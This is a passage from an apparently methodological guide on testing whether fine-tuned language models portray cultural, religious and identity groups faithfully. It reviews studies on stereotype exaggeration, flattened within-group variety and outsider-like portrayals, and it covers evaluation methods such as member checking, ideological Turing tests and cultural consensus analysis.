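Suppose the similarities are 0.20 for the simulation, 0.05 for the default persona and 0.35 for the default topic. The score is (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.35 − 0.05) = 0.5. The simulated posts are halfway between what GPT-4 writes about health with no persona specified and what it writes as a nonbinary person with no topic specified.

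The classifier could distinguish every persona from the default one, with an average accuracy above 95% for each persona in the interviews. In the forum posts, exaggeration was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. It was also higher for broad, uncontroversial topics such as health than for specific questions. When the topic was computers and electronics, the nonbinary persona's posts were about identity. A developer should therefore include mundane subjects in the test, such as a broken laptop, where the group's religion or politics is less relevant.

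This test's main weakness is that it uses no writing by real people. It compares GPT-4's portrayal of a group with GPT-4's idea of that group, so a stereotype in both may go unnoticed. The simulated women had low exaggeration scores, yet one of them, when given no topic, praised her new vacuum cleaner. Cheng and colleagues warn that texts with low scores may still contain stereotypes.

A high score can also be accurate, since Catholics writing about Easter ought to sound Catholic. To see whether it is, the developer can score members' own writing on the same axis. If real Catholics' posts score 0.45 on Easter and 0.05 on laptops, a model that scores 0.5 on both topics is close to them on Easter but caricatures them on laptops. With a fine-tuned model, the default person's texts may have to come from the original model. The developer should then check that the classifier isn't just detecting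 a change in length or formatting.

Later studies have found similar problems, although they don't amount to a full replication on current models. *Shachi* (2025) reran the CoMPosT experiment, but on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) prompted five models to describe themselves as members of various groups. Descriptions of nonbinary personas again contained the most words that marked them out as a group and were among the least varied, while descriptions of male personas were among the most varied. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) placed such personas in simulated social networks and found that their internal instructions did more than their demographic labels to polarise the networks.

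For survey answers, exaggeration is easier to measure because human data are available. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, calculate how far each country's answers are from the average of all the countries, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They do this for people and for a model, then divide:

divergence preserved = average divergence among simulated countries / average divergence among real countries

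A figure below 100% means the model makes countries too similar, and one above 100% means it exaggerates their differences. The researchers prompted four open models on six World Values Survey questions and a personality test. When the prompt named only the country, the figure was between 184% and 501%. When it gave a detailed persona with beliefs, habits and a social life, the figure fell to between 14% and 59%. Part of that fall comes from the study's design, because the researchers drew the personal details from the same fixed list for every country.

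A developer who looked only at the usual distance from human answers would probably have chosen the detailed personas, which had the lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence in six of eight comparisons. But that distance is not very sensitive to flattening. When Chae and colleagues moved each country's real WVS answers a fifth of the way towards the average, only 62% of the divergence between countries remained, yet the resulting error was just 0.5% of a typical model's. Their own measure needs an ordinary accuracy score alongside it, because a model that swapped Indians' and Americans' answers would still score 100%.

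### Speaking as outsiders do

A portrait can also be wrong because it reflects outsiders' ideas of a group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested for this with 3,200 human participants and 16 American identities, defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as members of a group, while non-members answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then prompted four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small open models) to answer as members, and measured whether the models' answers were closer to those of the members or the non-members.

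They collected 100 answers from each source and deleted explicit identity words such as "woman", so that these words alone could not decide the result. One measure compares each model answer's distance to the nearest answer by a member with its distance to the nearest imitation. They used six such measures on each of the four models, for a total of 24 comparisons per question.

When asked what it is like to have a given identity in America, the models were significantly closer to outsiders in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. On two political questions, they were closer to outsiders in 32 of 48 comparisons for nonbinary people, 27 for people with impaired vision and 15 for White people. Tasks such as judging whether a message was toxic showed little effect. The failure therefore depends on both the group and the question,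 and an average over all 16 identities would hide these differences.

In one answer, GPT-4 wrote about immigration as a person with impaired vision and mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. A sighted person imagining blindness might well think of this, but blind people presumably have opinions about immigration unrelated to their eyesight.

Wang and colleagues blame the training text, which rarely comes with information about who wrote it. When a text mentions that somebody is blind or nonbinary, the author may well be an outsider, so a model learns to associate the label with text about the group as much as with text by its members. Names, however, often appear beside text that the named person wrote, and the results of using them offer some support for this explanation. When the researchers replaced "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the answers usually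 moved closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way. Names made less difference for White personas.

Blandness could also explain the result. If outsiders' imitations are blander than members' answers, any bland text will be closer to the imitations, whatever the model has learned about the group. A developer can check this by adding the model's answers to prompts that name no identity to the comparison. If those are also closer to the imitations, blandness may be the problem.

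**Members' own writing.** Wang and colleagues say they make no claim about models trained on a new dataset that links texts to their authors' identities. Fine-tuning on members' writing is close to this case, and it should weaken the cause they describe, because every new text comes from inside the group. But it doesn't erase what the original model learned from outsiders, and on subjects that members seldom write about, the fine-tuned model may have little else to draw on. A prompt such as "answer as a Buddhist" could also bring back the original model's associations with that word, so it may be safer to ask the question without a label, in the form that members' own texts use.

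Members' texts can also contain outsiders' views, as when forum posts quote critics. Members generalise about themselves too, so even their own words can teach a model a stereotype.

The direct test is to repeat the experiment on both the original and the fine-tuned model. The developer collects answers from members and imitations from outsiders, then checks whether fine-tuning moves the model's answers away from the imitations and towards the members' answers. The most informative questions are on subjects missing from the training texts. If the answers move only on subjects those texts cover, the model may have learned what members say about them while still answering other questions as an outsider would.

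### Losing the variety within a group

Wang and colleagues also found that the models portrayed each group as too uniform. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. When answering as nonbinary people, the models often produced complaints about others ignoring their pronouns, whereas some nonbinary participants described using more than one set of pronouns or objected to assumptions about who qualifies as nonbinary. Raising GPT-4's temperature, which controls how random its replies are, did not solve the problem because the model began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

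The researchers attribute this uniformity to training that rewards a model for predicting likely text, but that explanation is doubtful. The usual training penalty is lowest when a model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so if 30% of members hold a view, the best prediction gives it a 30% probability. A model can still lose variety if it always picks the most likely answer, or if later training narrows its choices.

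*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) presents evidence that training a model to follow instructions can make its answers less varied. The study gave models descriptions of real WVS respondents from 12 countries and compared the standard deviation of the models' answers with that of people's answers. Llama 3.1 70B had 1.22 times the human standard deviation before any instruction training. Tulu 3, a version of the same model, had 0.59 times the human standard deviation after the first stage of that training, with almost no gain in accuracy.

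Ziaei then fine-tuned a later version of Tulu 3 on WVS answers. The training presented each respondent's own answer as better than another respondent's answer to the same question. Accuracy on new questions rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the spread fell from 0.64 to 0.50 times the human spread. The fine-tuned model kept between 70% and 87% of the spread in five Western countries but only 11% in Nigeria. A developer who reported accuracy alone would have called the fine-tuning an improvement for Nigerians, whose answers the model predicted correctly 60.9% of the time.

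The most striking case was a question on how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10. The model predicted 1 for all 1,544 respondents. That is the most common answer overall, but the average answer was 3.44 in Kenya and 2.23 in Nigeria. The prediction hides a disagreement that matters to Kenyan women, even though it isn't a hostile stereotype and many Kenyans would prefer it to the truth.

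### The pull towards the group's centre

Some researchers treat lost variety as evidence of stereotyping. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) prompted seven models with profiles of 1,000 WVS respondents, which included each person's age, education, occupation, continent and social class. The models answered 55 questions for each person. The team then tested whether the model's answers were closer to the median answers of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were.

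If a random member of the group answered in place of the person, this would happen about half the time, so the human baseline is about 50%. For Qwen2.5-72B it happened 83.2% of the time. Two further measures compare a model's answers with people's:

variance ratio = spread within groups in the model / spread within groups among people

bias amplification = distance between groups in the model / distance between groups among people

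The table shows the averages over six ways of grouping people.

| Model | Pulled towards the centre | Variance ratio | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.2% | 0.57 | 1.46 |
| GPT-5.1 | 80.8% | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.8% | 0.57 | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.4% | 0.49 | 1.40 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.9% | 1.04 | 1.77 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.3% | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0% | 0.58 | 0.52 |

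Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models replace individuals with demographic prototypes. But a model that knows only a few facts about someone has a good reason to answer near the centre. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) sets out the arithmetic:

average squared error = variance within the group + (group average − model's answer)²

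Suppose six out of ten members answer 2 and the other four answer 7. The average is 4 and the variance is 6. A model that always answers 4 has an average squared error of 6, the lowest possible, though no member gave that answer. A model that picks a random member's answer each time has an error of 12. Demographic facts usually reveal little about a person's opinions. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite an earlier study in which characteristics such as gender, age and education explained under 10% of the variation in people's judgements in most subjective tasks.

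An ideal guesser given only demographics would therefore stay close to the centre and score near 100% on the study's main measure, without any false belief about the group. It would also pass the team's check on whether the pull is demographic, which shuffles the group labels 10,000 times, because its answers would follow the groups. The instructions were to give precise, personalised answers, which is closer to asking for a best guess than for the answer of a random group member.

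The team replies that Qwen2.5-7B pulled 69.4% of people towards the centre even though the profiles made its answers less accurate, with the average correlation falling from 0.60 to 0.55. They say this rules out the possibility that the model was pursuing accuracy. It does show that the pull can occur without improving accuracy, but a model could still be predicting the likeliest answer, just inaccurately. Qwen2.5-7B was also one of the two models whose pull was not clearly demographic, since only three of the six groupings were statistically significant.

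Bias amplification is better evidence of stereotyping. Missing information should reduce the variety within groups, but there is no reason it should push groups further apart than they really are. On this reading, GPT-5.1's results are compatible with missing information, since it showed little variety within groups but kept the distances between them roughly right. Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 exaggerated those distances by 40% or more. QwQ-32B exaggerated them the most, even though it showed as much variety within groups as people do, so it would have passed a test of variety alone.

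The study's proposed remedy is less convincing, because a model can move away from the centre of a group without getting any closer to the individual. When the team replaced the profiles with short conversations about careers or investments, all seven models moved away from the group centres, and GPT-5.1's figure fell from 80.8% to 32.4%. But GPT-5 had written the users' side of these conversations from the same kind of demographic profile, so they contained no real information about the person's values. GPT-5.1's average correlation with people's answers also fell, from 0.61 to between 0.54 and 0.57.

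### How much missing information explains

To separate missing information from stereotyping, researchers have to compare how much a profile reveals about real people with how much it changes a model's answers. Suchecki and Florès (2026) did this in *Answering the persona, not the person* with 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey in 28 countries. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini a detailed profile of each respondent, including personal values, and asked 15 attitude questions the respondent had also answered.

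Among people, the profile accounted for 19.2% of the variation in answers. An ideal guesser who gave the average answer for each profile would produce exactly that much variation. The profile-driven variation in the models' answers equaled 61.7% of the total human variation for Gemini and 46.8% for GPT-5-mini, or 3.2 and 2.4 times the ideal guesser's variation. The models' answers therefore depended on the profile far more than people's answers did, and missing information can't explain the excess.

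The models were also less accurate than the ideal guesser, whose answers would have a correlation of about 0.44 (the square root of 0.192) with individuals' real ones. The models' correlations were 0.28 and 0.26. They tended to rely on whichever detail in the profile was closest in meaning to the question. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable part of Gemini's answers and about 70% of GPT-5-mini's, compared with a third of people's. A model might treat someone who values tradition as a traditionalist on every subject, although real people are less consistent.

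The problem persists in newer models. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, prompted three models with the demographics and politics of Americans who had answered one of three surveys. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one, and the spread within each party was 41% to 91% of the real spread. GPT-6.1-Sol was the worst on both counts, although the researchers tested it on only one survey and had it answer all the questions at once. Party explained up to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as it does among people. That figure overstates how much the models exaggerate the gap between parties, since reducing the differences within each party would raise it even if the gap were correct.

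Making the answers more random is a poor fix. On one model, Bang and colleagues tried higher temperatures, instructions to be diverse and invented life stories. The simulated people then contradicted themselves, and were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real people who answered again ten days later. The team's own method produces a more realistic population by giving each persona stable, invented departures from its party's views. But this variety comes from the researchers' assumptions, so a developer could not use it to show that the model has learned how a group's members disagree.

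Ziaei applied a similar test to the model fine-tuned on the WVS, by estimating how much spread an ideal guesser would keep given only the descriptions. On average, it would keep 31% of the human spread. The model kept less than the ideal guesser in Nigeria (11% against 31%), Ethiopia (16% against 38%) and Kenya (25% against 33%), so Ziaei concludes that it failed to use information it had. In the United States, the model kept 73%, compared with 41% for the ideal guesser. Because the model gave one fixed answer per description, all of that spread came from differences between descriptions. It may well be the same overreaction to the profile that Suchecki and Florès found, although Ziaei treats the Western results as the better ones.

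Neither conclusion is certain, because Ziaei's ideal guesser gives averages while the model had to choose a whole number. If 1 is the most common answer for every kind of Nigerian, a model that always chooses the most common answer will show no spread in its answers, even if it has learned exactly how Nigerians' views differ. To avoid this problem, a developer should record the model's probabilities for all the options and calculate its average answer from them.

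Fuller descriptions don't always help, which suggests that missing information is not the whole explanation. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), a study from Adobe, found that richer descriptions made simulated people more alike and failed to preserve the disagreement within groups. In a small experiment by Zhong and colleagues, adding statements drawn from each person's own survey answers raised GPT-5.1's pull towards the centre from 81.4% to 93.3%. But the kind of information matters. In a study cited by Ziaei, a model given two-hour interviews with people predicted their survey answers 85% as accurately as they reproduced those answers themselves two weeks later.

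The same test works for a model of a single culture. The developer asks it to answer as men and women, or as people of different ages and regions, and compares its answers with a survey of that culture. If the gaps between subgroups are larger than in the survey, the model is stereotyping them. If the gaps are right but the answers vary too little within each subgroup, the model may only lack information about individuals, but the developer still can't claim that it reproduces the group's spread of opinions.

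### Stereotypes that appear only in predictions

A model can avoid stereotypes in its writing and still rely on them when it predicts what people think. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, without fine-tuning it, on the plots of 80 films from China, India, Iran and the United States. People from each country read the plots and wrote down the social norms they noticed, such as "it is immoral to carry on an affair while being married". GPT-4o did the same, and other people from that country rated both sets of norms.

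GPT-4o's norms were about as accurate as the human ones but more generic. They were also less stereotypical, which surprised the researchers. People may be less careful about stereotyping their own group, and GPT-4o's safety training probably makes it avoid anything that sounds like a stereotype.

The team then selected 338 norms that touched on stereotypes and asked GPT-4o how strongly someone from a given country would agree with each. With no persona, GPT-4o agreed that "It is bad to work all of the time", but it mostly disagreed when answering as a Chinese person. The Chinese raters moderately agreed. GPT-4o's prediction matches a familiar stereotype about China and leaves out the young people there who have objected to working from nine to nine, six days a week.

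In another case, GPT-4o expected Indians to agree that "It is commendable to marry within your own religion". The Indian raters did agree, though they also considered the norm stereotypical. The prediction may therefore be a fair description of what most Indians think, but it would become a stereotype if a chatbot assumed that a particular Indian user disapproved of her cousin's interfaith marriage.

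The researchers picked out these examples and don't report how often GPT-4o's predictions were wrong across all 338 norms. Only about five people rated each norm, and many of them lived in English-speaking countries, so their views on overwork may differ from those of people in Shanghai. The method is still useful for checking any fine-tuned model. A developer who reads only the model's essays should also ask it what percentage of members would agree with each of several common stereotypes and their opposites, then put the same statements to a proper sample of members.

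## Asking members of the group to judge the model

A developer can compare a model with a group's surveys and writings without asking the group what it thinks of the result. The best-known argument for asking comes from Wilfred Cantwell Smith's 1959 essay *Comparative Religion*, which was aimed at scholars. Smith proposed that a statement about a religion is valid only if the religion's believers can acknowledge it. He wrote that anything he said about Islam as a living faith was valid only in so far as Muslims could say "amen" to it.

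Smith's principle covers only what a faith means to the people who hold it, which is what he meant by "religion". He accepted that an outsider can discover historical facts that believers don't know and may not want to hear, so a monk's indignation would not refute Schopen's evidence from inscriptions. He also thought believers could speak with authority only about the present, since few of them recognise how much their religion has changed. A description of their faith fails if they reject it, but their approval does not make it true, because a writer can "flatter or beguile" them, and language models are good at both.

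The obvious objection is that believers disagree. Bruce Lincoln (1996), in *Theses on Method*, warned that scholars often mistake the dominant part of a group for the whole, as when they take the statements of male elders to represent the religion of the Nuer, a people of South Sudan. He also argued that anyone who lets the people under study set the terms of the description has stopped being a scholar and become something else, perhaps a friend or a cheerleader. Stevens (1985), in *Wilfred Cantwell Smith's Concept of Faith*, complained that Smith undervalued religious institutions and could not handle traditions that make conflicting claims well. Still, Burke (1984), in *Must the Description of a Religion be Acceptable to a Believer?*, described the view that believers must find the description acceptable as widely held.

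Lincoln's second objection is strong when a historian wants to explain why a doctrine arose. It is weaker against a developer, whose claim about a model usually depends on the members' own judgment. If Muslims don't recognise their faith in a model's account of what prayer means to them, the developer can't defend the claim by citing a good survey score. Members' judgment doesn't settle historical facts, however, such as the date of a battle.

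### Returning the findings to members

Qualitative researchers use a method called member checking, which they usually trace to Egon Guba and Yvonna Lincoln. They take preliminary findings back to the participants, who correct or clarify them before the final analysis. A developer could adapt this method to a fine-tuned model.

1. Return to the people whose writing or survey answers trained the model, or to others in the same community.
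2. Show them the model's actual answers on a range of subjects. A score or a summary gives them too little to correct.
3. Ask what is wrong, what is missing and what the model overstates.
4. Revise the training data or the claim, and keep a list of the objections that led to no change.
5. Show the members answers to new questions. If they see only the old ones, the developer may have patched those and nothing else.

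Rakowski, Cao Tien and colleagues (2026), in *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking*, describe a large example from outside AI. They had interviewed people around a national park in Vietnam about the pressures that lead villagers to break conservation rules. In late 2024 they returned for 18 sessions with 88 people, including villagers, park staff and charity staff. In the villages, men and women met in separate groups. They looked at pictures of each pressure, said whether any were missing, and ranked the pressures again by importance.

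The study shows how easily researchers can lose control over who takes part. Village heads recruited the villagers, and two of the communities met in the village head's house, which may have been a poor setting for discussing poaching. The park's management chose which staff would attend, and all nine were men. Of the 88 people, 52 (59%) had not taken part before, so they could say whether the findings fitted their own experience but not whether the researchers had understood the original interviews. Newcomers are an advantage when judging a model said to represent a whole community, because they had no part in producing the training data.

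Member checking can change results. *Navigating concurrent public health emergencies*, a study of Indigenous people's experiences in British Columbia, invited six of its interviewees to help with the analysis, using coloured paper and markers to connect ideas. They confirmed some themes but also prompted the researchers to revise concepts that did not match their experience and to merge others.

*Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* counts the belief that good research requires member checking as one of ten common misperceptions. Participants often can't judge whether a finding is accurate once the researcher has combined many people's answers and removed the context. They may also want to revise what they said earlier. A Buddhist who sees a blunt answer about money in monasteries might ask the developer to soften it because it is embarrassing, even if it is accurate.

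Members can also be too lenient, since a warm and fluent answer is pleasant to read. A developer can measure this by mixing in answers with planted errors, such as a misattributed saying or a ruling from the wrong school of law. If members approve 85% of the model's answers and 80% of the ones with planted errors, their approval is weak evidence of accuracy. The panel should also see answers by members and by the model before fine-tuning, without knowing which is which.

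### Hiding the model among real members

In a blind test, members talk to the model and to real members and try to tell them apart. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, a version in which a person does the imitating, in a post on Econlib (2011). In Alan Turing's test, a judge tries to distinguish a computer from a person in conversation. Caplan was replying to Paul Krugman, who had said that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives could not explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room. Liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would then take the same test among libertarians.

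To test a Catholic model, a developer would put it in a chat with five Catholics and have other Catholics ask the questions. A judge who guesses at random which participant is the model will be right one time in six, so about five of 30 judges should pick it by chance. If all 30 watch the same conversation, though, they are judging a single performance, which may have been lucky. Holding many conversations, with different Catholics in each, is better.

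Caplan insisted on comparing like with like, such as professors with professors. Likewise, if the model is supposed to talk like an ordinary parishioner, the five humans should not be priests. Judges might also recognize the model by cues unrelated to Catholicism, such as replies that arrive in two seconds with perfect punctuation. The developer can set a common length and delay, correct everyone's spelling, and ask judges to explain their votes, to distinguish objections to general manner ("It was too polite") from objections specific to Catholicism ("no Catholic would call it that").

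One of Caplan's readers suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would find it easier to fool other liberals than to fool conservatives. This suggests running the test with outsiders as judges too, as a control. A model that fools outsiders but not members has probably learned how outsiders see the group.

The judges' own stereotypes are harder to deal with. Catholics who expect every real Catholic to oppose contraception may vote that a real Catholic who uses it is the model. The developer should therefore also count the votes against each human. If members with unusual opinions get more votes than the model does, the judges are judging conformity, and the model may have passed by being more typical than any real person.

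The test also doesn't measure variety. A model could play the same devout grandmother in every conversation and pass each time. The developer could catch this by showing judges ten transcripts from the model and ten from a real parish, and asking which set came from the parish.

### Estimating what members agree on

Some questions about a culture, such as what a guest should bring to a wedding, have answers that members share but nobody has written down. In 1986, Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced cultural consensus analysis, which estimates both the answers and how well each member knows them, using only the pattern of agreement between members.

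The method assumes that member i knows a share Dᵢ of the answers and guesses the rest. Dᵢ is the member's competence. On questions with L options, two members give the same answer either because both know it or by luck, so the share of questions on which they match is

Mᵢⱼ = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

Rearranging gives

DᵢDⱼ = (L × Mᵢⱼ − 1)/(L − 1)

Everything on the right-hand side is known. Suppose Ana, Bea and Carla answer a long list of yes-or-no questions. Ana and Bea agree on 86% of them, Ana and Carla on 72.5%, and Bea and Carla on 70%. The formula gives 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40 as the products of each pair's competences. Ana's competence is then √(0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40) = 0.9, which makes Bea's 0.8 and Carla's 0.5. With more people, factor analysis finds the competences that best fit all the pairs. The researcher then estimates the correct answer to each question, giving more weight to members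 with higher competence.

A developer can score a model against these answers, as long as the model wasn't used to produce them. If the model's answers match them on 80% of the yes-or-no questions, its competence is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, between Bea's and Carla's. This is more informative than a score of 80% because it shows how the model compares with real members.

The 1986 paper reported good results from as few as four people on familiar subjects. The arithmetic supports this. Four members with a competence of 0.8 are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and at least three of them are right on about 95% of the questions. But this assumes that the group shares a single answer to each question. Four people are too few to estimate what percentage of Catholics want women priests. They may also make the same mistakes if they all learned from the same teacher.

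Researchers can partly check the assumption. By a common rule of thumb, the first factor should be at least three times as large as the second, and no panelist should have a negative competence score. If the panel is split evenly between two factions, the second factor will usually be too large, and the developer should not claim that the model knows a single answer for the whole culture.

This check can miss a small group of dissenters. If a panel of thirty includes three reformers, the first factor might still dominate and the reformers might receive low competence scores, even though they know the customary answer and reject it. To avoid this, the questions should ask what most people in the community expect, not what the member thinks is right. The method also gives no special weight to office, so if 29 laypeople outvote a bishop on a point of doctrine, the bishop will receive a low competence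 score. That is reasonable for customs such as wedding gifts, but not for a model that claims to state official teaching.

### Letting members choose the criteria

In all three procedures so far, the developer can still decide what counts as a good answer. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, argue that this is a general weakness of cultural benchmarks. They examined 20 benchmarks, although their table has 21 rows. They judge that 16 of the 21 use a few annotators to represent a whole group, and that six treat a majority judgement as the correct answer even where members disagree. They recommend that group members help define the categories and criteria, and that benchmarks record disputes and the reasons for them.

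These counts are the researchers' own judgements and should be treated as approximate. One of the 21 entries, CoCo-LM, is a method for training language models, not a cultural benchmark. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* is also a position paper, so it doesn't test whether its recommendations would produce better benchmarks.

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, tried something close to this with image generators, working with 11 people in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. The term "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a thick description of a wink explains what the wink meant, not only that one eye closed. An earlier study, *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), held focus groups in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan on generated images.

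Each participant first wrote prompts about their own culture, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore. The researchers generated the images, and participants commented on whether each was a good representation. The researchers deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined. Participants then discussed the images in workshops of about four hours. The researchers drew five criteria from the comments and workshop transcripts. The last column of the table lists what each criterion might detect in a text model.

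| Criterion | A complaint about the images | A possible equivalent in text |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower has the wrong shape | The wrong date for a festival |
| Missingness | No Sri Lankan beaches, post offices or railway stations | Advice to a grieving Hindu that omits the funeral rites |
| Specificity | Saris in a generic northern Indian style | A Shafi'i ruling for a Hanafi user |
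| Coherence | People boating at a Sikh temple | An imam who hears confessions |
| Connotation | Every Pakistani man has a beard | Every story about a village is about poverty |

Most automatic tests check only for incorrectness. Outsiders could learn to check for some of the other faults, but participants often relied on knowledge they found hard to put into words, and a few could say only that an image had the wrong "vibe". One participant thought he would do no better with another continent, because he already had a biased view of Africa.

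Participants also disagreed about what makes a good image. One participant in Pakistan wanted pictures of women to show the traditional clothes that most women wear in a bazaar. Another replied that all the pictures showed the same culture, and that one in four could show a woman from a more modern setting. They disagreed about whether a picture should show what is usual or correct a foreign stereotype. Neither was mistaken about what Pakistani women wear, so more data about clothing would not settle the disagreement.

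The study has limits as a model of shared control. Participants supplied the complaints, but the researchers, who work at Google, sorted them into the five criteria and don't report how often each criterion came up. Members' criteria can also reward stereotypes. Some Sri Lankans wanted more national symbols, such as the Naa tree and the national bird. An image generator that put both in every picture would satisfy them on missingness, but its pictures would be caricatures.

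### What members consider important

A model can describe a culture accurately but focus on things its members consider less important. In *Cultural Authenticity*, MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in nine countries, using a survey that had asked people which artifacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important. A Gemini model sorted the answers into 11 categories, such as cuisine, customs and architecture, and the researchers used each category's share of the labels to measure its importance in that country. They then prompted three general models, with no cultural fine-tuning, to describe each country in 425 replies, and calculated each category's share in the same way.

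GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku matched people's priorities less well in countries that are culturally further from the United States. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such trend. The three models' errors were almost identical, with correlations of about 0.97. The researchers interpret this as a shared bias from training, similar to a tourist's view of a culture.

A simpler explanation for much of that figure is that people gave short answers (one Brazilian wrote only "accents"), while the models wrote long descriptions that covered nearly everything. If a model mentions all 11 categories in every reply, each category gets a share of 1/11, or about 9%. In Japan, architecture and physical spaces made up 56% of people's labels, so any such model will be about 47 points too low on that category. Three models that cover every category would make nearly the same errors even if they had been trained on different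 texts. The researchers defend the difference in tasks as realistic, because users do ask models for general descriptions, but a fair test of priorities would ask the model the same question as the people and limit it to an answer of the same length.

The human priorities are also less reliable than they look. Architecture and physical spaces came first in every country, with an average of 45%, while values, norms and beliefs averaged only 7%. These figures don't fit well with the idea that people care about deep values while models focus on sights. The question's mention of "artifacts" may have encouraged people to name objects. The labels can also be incomplete. One Japanese person listed shrines, temples, visits to graves and the Buddhist festival of Obon, and the reply was labelled as architecture, events, customs and values, but not as religious ritual. The team checked 258 replies and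 found 97% of the labels accurate, but that check doesn't catch missing labels. Asking the people who wrote the replies to review the labels would have been a good use of member checking.

### When people expect religion in an answer

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) studies one kind of omission in detail. The researchers belong to the Consortium for the Evaluation of Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI) and work at four religious universities in the United States (Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva). They collected 343 everyday questions that don't mention religion, such as how to practise forgiveness. Most came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and others came from the consortium's partners. Jewish contributors, for example, wrote about dress codes at work and whom to marry.

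Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* gives the results, by topic, of a study that surveyed 1,125 US adults. Each adult rated ten questions from 1 to 5 on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders. The researchers then put 150 of the questions to 27 general models, none adapted to a faith, and used another model to check the answers for any mention of religion.

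| Topic | People expected religion | Models mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Personal ethics | 45% | 5% |

The gap is large, but the researchers built the 150-question test from the questions with the greatest mismatch between people and models. Axios does not mention this selection. The researchers had also used a language model earlier to keep only questions to which a strong answer would probably be incomplete without religion or something like it. On the full set of 343 questions, people's average rating was about 3 ("maybe"), and models still seldom mentioned religion. The direction of the result is therefore credible, but the percentages don't describe everyday questions in general.

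The selection may also explain a contradiction in the paper. According to the abstract, models mention religion more readily for abstract questions about death and meaning than for practical ones about grief or marriage. But in the final test, the rate of mentioning religion was among the highest for grief and lowest for worldview and ethics. If models mentioned religion when asked about death, those questions had a smaller mismatch and were more likely to be dropped.

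The two columns also measure different things, as Wingate and colleagues acknowledge. People rated what they would expect in a conversation "between two ordinary people", which is not the same as what they want from a chatbot. The automatic judge seems to have been strict. The rubric gives full credit for mentioning any religious leader, yet GPT-5.4 got zero for an answer that suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor".

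The more useful finding for a model that claims to represent one faith is that religious people expected more religion than others did. An average over all Americans is therefore the wrong target for both a Catholic model and a secular one. But the survey can't be used to set a Catholic target for each question. About 22% of respondents, or some 246 people, were Catholic, and at ten ratings each they would have given about seven ratings per question. A developer would need a new survey of Catholics, and should ask both what they expect and what they would want.

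### Who may speak for the group

Every procedure in this section depends on who is on the panel, and the right panel depends on what the developer has claimed. A random sample of churchgoers would be a good panel for a claim about what churchgoers think, but a poor one for a claim about official doctrine. For a claim about personal advice, the panel needs people who have asked for such advice as well as trained advisers.

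People can disagree about who counts as a member. A developer could define Catholics by baptism, attendance at Mass or what they call themselves, and each definition would produce a different panel. The developer should publish its definition before recruiting anyone, because it is tempting to decide afterwards that the harshest critics were not real members. People who have left a religion can't judge whether the model represents them as members, but they may be very good at spotting errors that current members politely overlook.

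Organisations that help with recruitment have their own interests. One Pakistani participant in Qadri and colleagues' workshops pointed out that officials and ambassadors would want the best images of Pakistan, whereas the participants wanted to see stray cats and electricity poles. Clergy might likewise prefer a model that describes the laity as more obedient than they are. Lincoln's warning about the dominant part of a group applies here. The practical answer is to recruit through several independent routes.

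Even an honest panel knows less about its own group than outsiders assume. In the same workshop, two participants described different ways of celebrating the festival of Nauroz, one with egg-breaking contests and the other with music and sports. A third participant had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi. A woman from Kashmir explained that adding women in hijabs might look like diversity elsewhere, but in Kashmir it just showed the majority. She also wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women who were not Muslim.

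Members also differ by age and by whether they still live in the country. A Punjabi participant remembered a mother and grandmother who covered their heads, but had not seen village women do so recently. Someone whose family emigrated forty years ago might remember the older custom and mark the newer one as a mistake. Emigrants are members too, and many of a model's users may be emigrants, but the developer should report their judgements separately from those of people who live in the country.

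### Small panels and divided ones

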